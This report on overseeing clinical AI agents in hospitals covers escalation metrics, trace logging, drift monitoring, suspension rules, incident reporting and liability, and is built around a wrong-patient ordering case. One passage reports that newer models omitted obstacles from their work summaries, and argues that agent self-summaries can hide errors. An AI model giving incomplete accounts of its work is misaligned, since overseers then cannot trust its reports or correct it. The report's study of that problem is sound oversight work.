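A missed escalation is a case that the agent should have handed to a person but did not, or handed over too late for that person to help. A needless escalation is a case that the agent handed over despite having the information and permission to finish it correctly.

Evaluators should judge both by what the agent could have known at the time. In the wrong-patient case, the agent missed an escalation, even if nobody blames it for the bed move. The man's potassium had risen from 4.9 to 5.4 to 6.4, so a sudden reading of 4.1 without treatment was unusual enough to justify asking a person to check.

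Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases need a person, and the agent escalates 90 cases, including 48 of the 60.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | 12 of the 60 cases that needed a person | 20% |
| Needless escalations | 42 of the 940 that did not | 4.5% |
| Share of escalations that were needless | 42 of 90 | 47% |

The last two rows describe the same 42 cases. A vendor will probably quote the 4.5%, while a doctor who answers the pages will notice the 47%.

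Needless escalations are easy to count because a person sees each one. In Utah, doctors judged 31% of Doctronic's escalations overly cautious. To find missed escalations, someone has to review cases that the agent closed alone. Here, 12 of those 910 cases should have been escalated, and a random 10% sample would have about a 28% chance of including none of them (0.9¹²). A hospital will learn more by also testing the agent on simulated cases that it should escalate.

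An escalation helps only if someone answers it. If the first doctor and a backup each answer 90% of the pages they receive within ten minutes, and they miss pages independently, 1% go unanswered. The share is higher if the same emergency, such as a cardiac arrest, can occupy both doctors. The hospital should therefore record how long a person takes to acknowledge each escalation, and treat an unanswered page as a failure even if the agent sent it correctly.

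### What a trace should record

The committee needs the agent's trace to find out how the woman came to receive the man's tests.

| Part of the trace | Entry in this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The man's potassium of 6.4, filed at 02:10 | Whose result started the work |
| Data read, with its age | Saved bed number, five hours old | Whether the agent relied on outdated data |
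| Tool calls and replies | Searched for bed 12, received the woman's number, ordered two tests | Where the wrong patient came in |
| Versions | Model, instructions and connecting software in use that night | Whether a recent update caused the fault |
| Permissions and approvals | Both orders delegated, no approval needed | Whether anyone had a chance to stop them |
| Escalations | None | Whether the agent asked for help |
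| Final state, read from the EHR | Two tests done for the woman, none ordered for the man | What still needs repair |

The age of the data is easy to leave out, but without it the trace would show that the agent searched for bed 12 and ordered tests for the patient there, which looks correct.

CHAI's framework includes a metric for trace coverage, the share of sessions with a complete trace. The trace must include tool calls, escalations, confirmations, timestamps and outputs, so that someone can replay the session later. The framework does not set a minimum level of coverage.

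Even when most cases have complete traces, the rest can include many of the errors. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 cases in a month and 1,960 have complete traces, which is 98%. The other 40 traces may be incomplete because of a software crash, when errors are also more likely. If 10 of the month's 20 errors fall in those 40 cases, the committee can reconstruct only half of the errors. Hospitals should therefore also report what share of known incidents have a complete trace.

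The EHR's access log can fill some gaps, but only if it shows who did what. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, warns that clinical AI tools often reach the EHR through shared service accounts, which hide the user behind a generic login. The article is a company blog post and gives no figures for how common this is. If six tools share one account, for example, the log will show that "AI service" opened the woman's chart, and the committee will have to work out which tool it was.

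Hospitals also need to decide how long to keep traces. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That may be too short for harm that develops slowly, such as kidney damage from an unsuitable dose. But traces contain patient data, so keeping them longer increases the risk to patients' privacy.

### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

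An agent's summary of its work can leave out mistakes the agent didn't notice, though a busy committee may prefer a clear summary to a list of tool calls. In this case the summary might read, "Repeat potassium 4.1, first sample probably faulty, case closed." That accurately describes the agent's conclusion but doesn't show that the result belonged to someone else, which the agent never noticed.

Summaries can also omit problems that the agent encountered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Similarly, an agent on a ward might summarise a patient's treatment without mentioning that its search of the drug chart had timed out.

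Separate software should therefore write the trace as each call happens, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. The summary is still useful to check against the trace. If the summary lists a repeat test for the man but the trace shows one for the woman, the mismatch identifies the error.

### Surveillance after deployment

The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* calls for monitoring a system's safety, clinical effectiveness, accuracy and reliability throughout its life.

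Surveillance starts with a locally measured baseline. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, describes a sepsis platform at Cleveland Clinic that covered more than 760,000 patient encounters. After rigorous local validation and with sustained monitoring, the platform identified 46% more sepsis cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold. According to the chapter, hospitals more often rely on vendors' accuracy figures that don't hold at their own site. The clinic's figures compare the platform with its older tools, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the monitoring.

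A baseline should include staff performance before deployment. Unless evaluators know how often doctors ordered tests for the wrong patient before then, they can't tell whether the agent reduced or increased these errors.

Performance can drift even when nobody has changed the agent. The patients may be sicker, or the laboratory may have adopted new codes. Suppose staff normally have to correct the potassium agent five times in 1,000 cases a month. Chance alone will raise the count to 10 or more in about 3% of months, so 10 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If the true rate doubles, this rule has a 54% chance of detecting the change in any one month and about a 90% chance within three months.

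Rescue counts miss some kinds of drift. If the laboratory renames its potassium test and the agent no longer recognises the results, it will open no cases, so staff will have nothing to rescue and the monthly report will suggest good performance. The hospital should also track how many cases the agent opens, since a fall from 30 a night to zero would reveal the fault by morning.

The system needs retesting after updates, including changes to the agent's instructions or to the software around the model. CHAI's framework includes a metric for the share of workflow steps, such as identity verification, that have a current set of tests to rerun. The wrong-patient case should be added to those tests. A vendor that hosts the model can change it without any action by the hospital, so the contract should require notice of changes.

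One test run is not enough to compare two versions of an agent. CHAI cites a study of agents in which the measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers used. If an agent scores 90% before an update and 87% after it, the drop could be due to chance. Repeated runs of both versions would help distinguish a real decline from this variation.

### When to suspend or downgrade an agent

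A hospital should set these conditions before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. A set for the potassium agent might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One order for the wrong patient | A doctor approves every order (A2) until the developer fixes the cause |
| The laboratory feed or the trace stops working | Stop the agent, and send fixed alerts to the doctor |
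| Ten or more rescues in a month | Investigate, and move to A2 if nobody finds the cause within a week |
| A new model version | A2 until it passes the repeated tests and a period of supervised use |
| An action that contributes to serious harm | Stop the agent until the committee has reviewed the case |

Night staff need the authority to stop the agent, because a committee that meets on weekdays cannot respond to problems overnight or at the weekend. They also need to practise working without the agent.

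Stopping an agent has its own risks. Suppose the agent orders tests for the wrong patient once in 20,000 orders and doctors do so once in 5,000. If the hospital hands all the orders back to doctors after a single error, it will have four times as many wrong-patient orders. Moving to A2 keeps the agent's help while a doctor checks each order, but the approval screen has to show which patient's result prompted the order. The hospital could also block any order for a patient other than the one whose data triggered it, which addresses this fault directly and takes little work.

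### Reporting routes and their gaps

No single system collects errors by clinical agents. These are the main routes in the United States and the European Union:

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent cases |
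| US device rules | Hospital | Deaths to the FDA and manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital patient-safety system | Staff, often voluntarily | Errors and near misses | Set locally |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer, to national authorities | Serious incidents, including those that might have caused serious harm | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |

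The first gap is that the FDA does not oversee AI products that are not medical devices (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A scheduling agent that delays an urgent blood test by three weeks could harm a patient without anyone having to file a device report with the FDA.

The rules also leave out many near misses. If the man recovers without serious injury, the US hospital has no duty to report the wrong-patient order, even if the agent is a device. The manufacturer would probably have to report it as a malfunction, since the same fault could kill someone if it happened again, but it can do so only if the hospital tells it about the order.

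Hospital patient-safety systems accept reports of near misses, but staff first have to recognise that software was involved. CHAI cites a study by Larsen and colleagues (2018), which found that 76 of 80,381 patient safety reports, about one in 1,060, were linked to healthcare IT downtime. This could mean that downtime rarely causes problems, or that staff seldom name it as the cause. An agent's search for the wrong bed is harder to notice than downtime, which is obvious to everyone on the ward. US law lets hospitals share reports confidentially with patient safety organisations, which encourages staff to be frank but can keep the details from other hospitals that use the same agent.

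In the EU, a hospital's duty to report device incidents depends largely on national law. The AI Act adds a reporting duty for high-risk AI, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because the device rules already cover physical harm. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals and developers need to check which date is in force.

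### Do reports identify AI as a cause?

Incident reports often don't contain enough information to tell whether a problem is related to AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) described a problem potentially related to the AI, and that another 148 (34%) gave too little information to tell. Even if every other judgement was right, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

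These reports were about products already known to contain AI. A report that describes only a delayed ECG would be even harder to trace to an agent.

The cause of an incident may also lie outside the algorithm. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports made to the FDA from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of events. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. Neither study covers agents that place orders. Reports are also a poor guide to how common each problem is, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

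The wrong-patient order would fit this pattern because it began with an outdated bed number. A useful report form would have a question about whether software started, suggested or carried out any step. It would also have fields for the product, its version and a trace identifier, which hospital software could fill in automatically so that nurses don't have to.

### Who is liable?

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the association's governance guidance from earlier that month. The framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The association reasons that doctors control too little of how AI is built and introduced to be the patient's main protection against it, according to *AI vendors,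 health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Yesil adds that, under the framework, human oversight cannot make up for inadequate design.

Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses require one party to a contract to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a developer's mistake.

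In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* describes an earlier AMA policy that already assigned liability to whoever mandates the use of AI, and to developers of autonomous clinical systems when those systems fail.

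The AMA's approach seems fair to the doctor in the wrong-patient case. She didn't approve the order and had no chance to stop it. The developer designed an agent that identified a patient by bed number, and the hospital let it act alone. The case for protecting her would be weaker if she had approved the order on a screen that clearly showed the mismatch. Complete protection could also give her less reason to check orders. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in how much protection they get.

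Hospitals and device makers have different priorities. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because many are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid post-launch monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Neither group was responding directly to the AMA's framework.

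Each position has some merit, but together they could leave nobody monitoring the system. A workable contract would have the hospital monitor local outcomes and share traces, because the developer can't see that a ward moved its patients at 23:00. The developer would compare faults across its customers, since the hospital can't see that the same fault occurred at four other sites.

Contracts can also determine who pays damages. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That defence looks weaker when an action is delegated to an AI system, since no doctor makes the final decision.

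In Medical Brief, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says that patients may struggle to show fault in an AI product's design or use, or to prove that the product caused their harm. The parties may also blame one another or have contracts that shift liability between them. A complete trace would make the cause easier to prove, if the patient's lawyers could obtain it.

Nobody seems to have tested how well any of these arrangements work for patients, at least in nursing. El Arab and colleagues found no empirical evaluation in that field of accountability or redress after an AI error. A hospital could start by recording, for its own incidents, how many affected patients learned that an agent was involved, how long that took, whether they received an explanation or compensation, and whether the developer fixed the fault before it affected anyone else.
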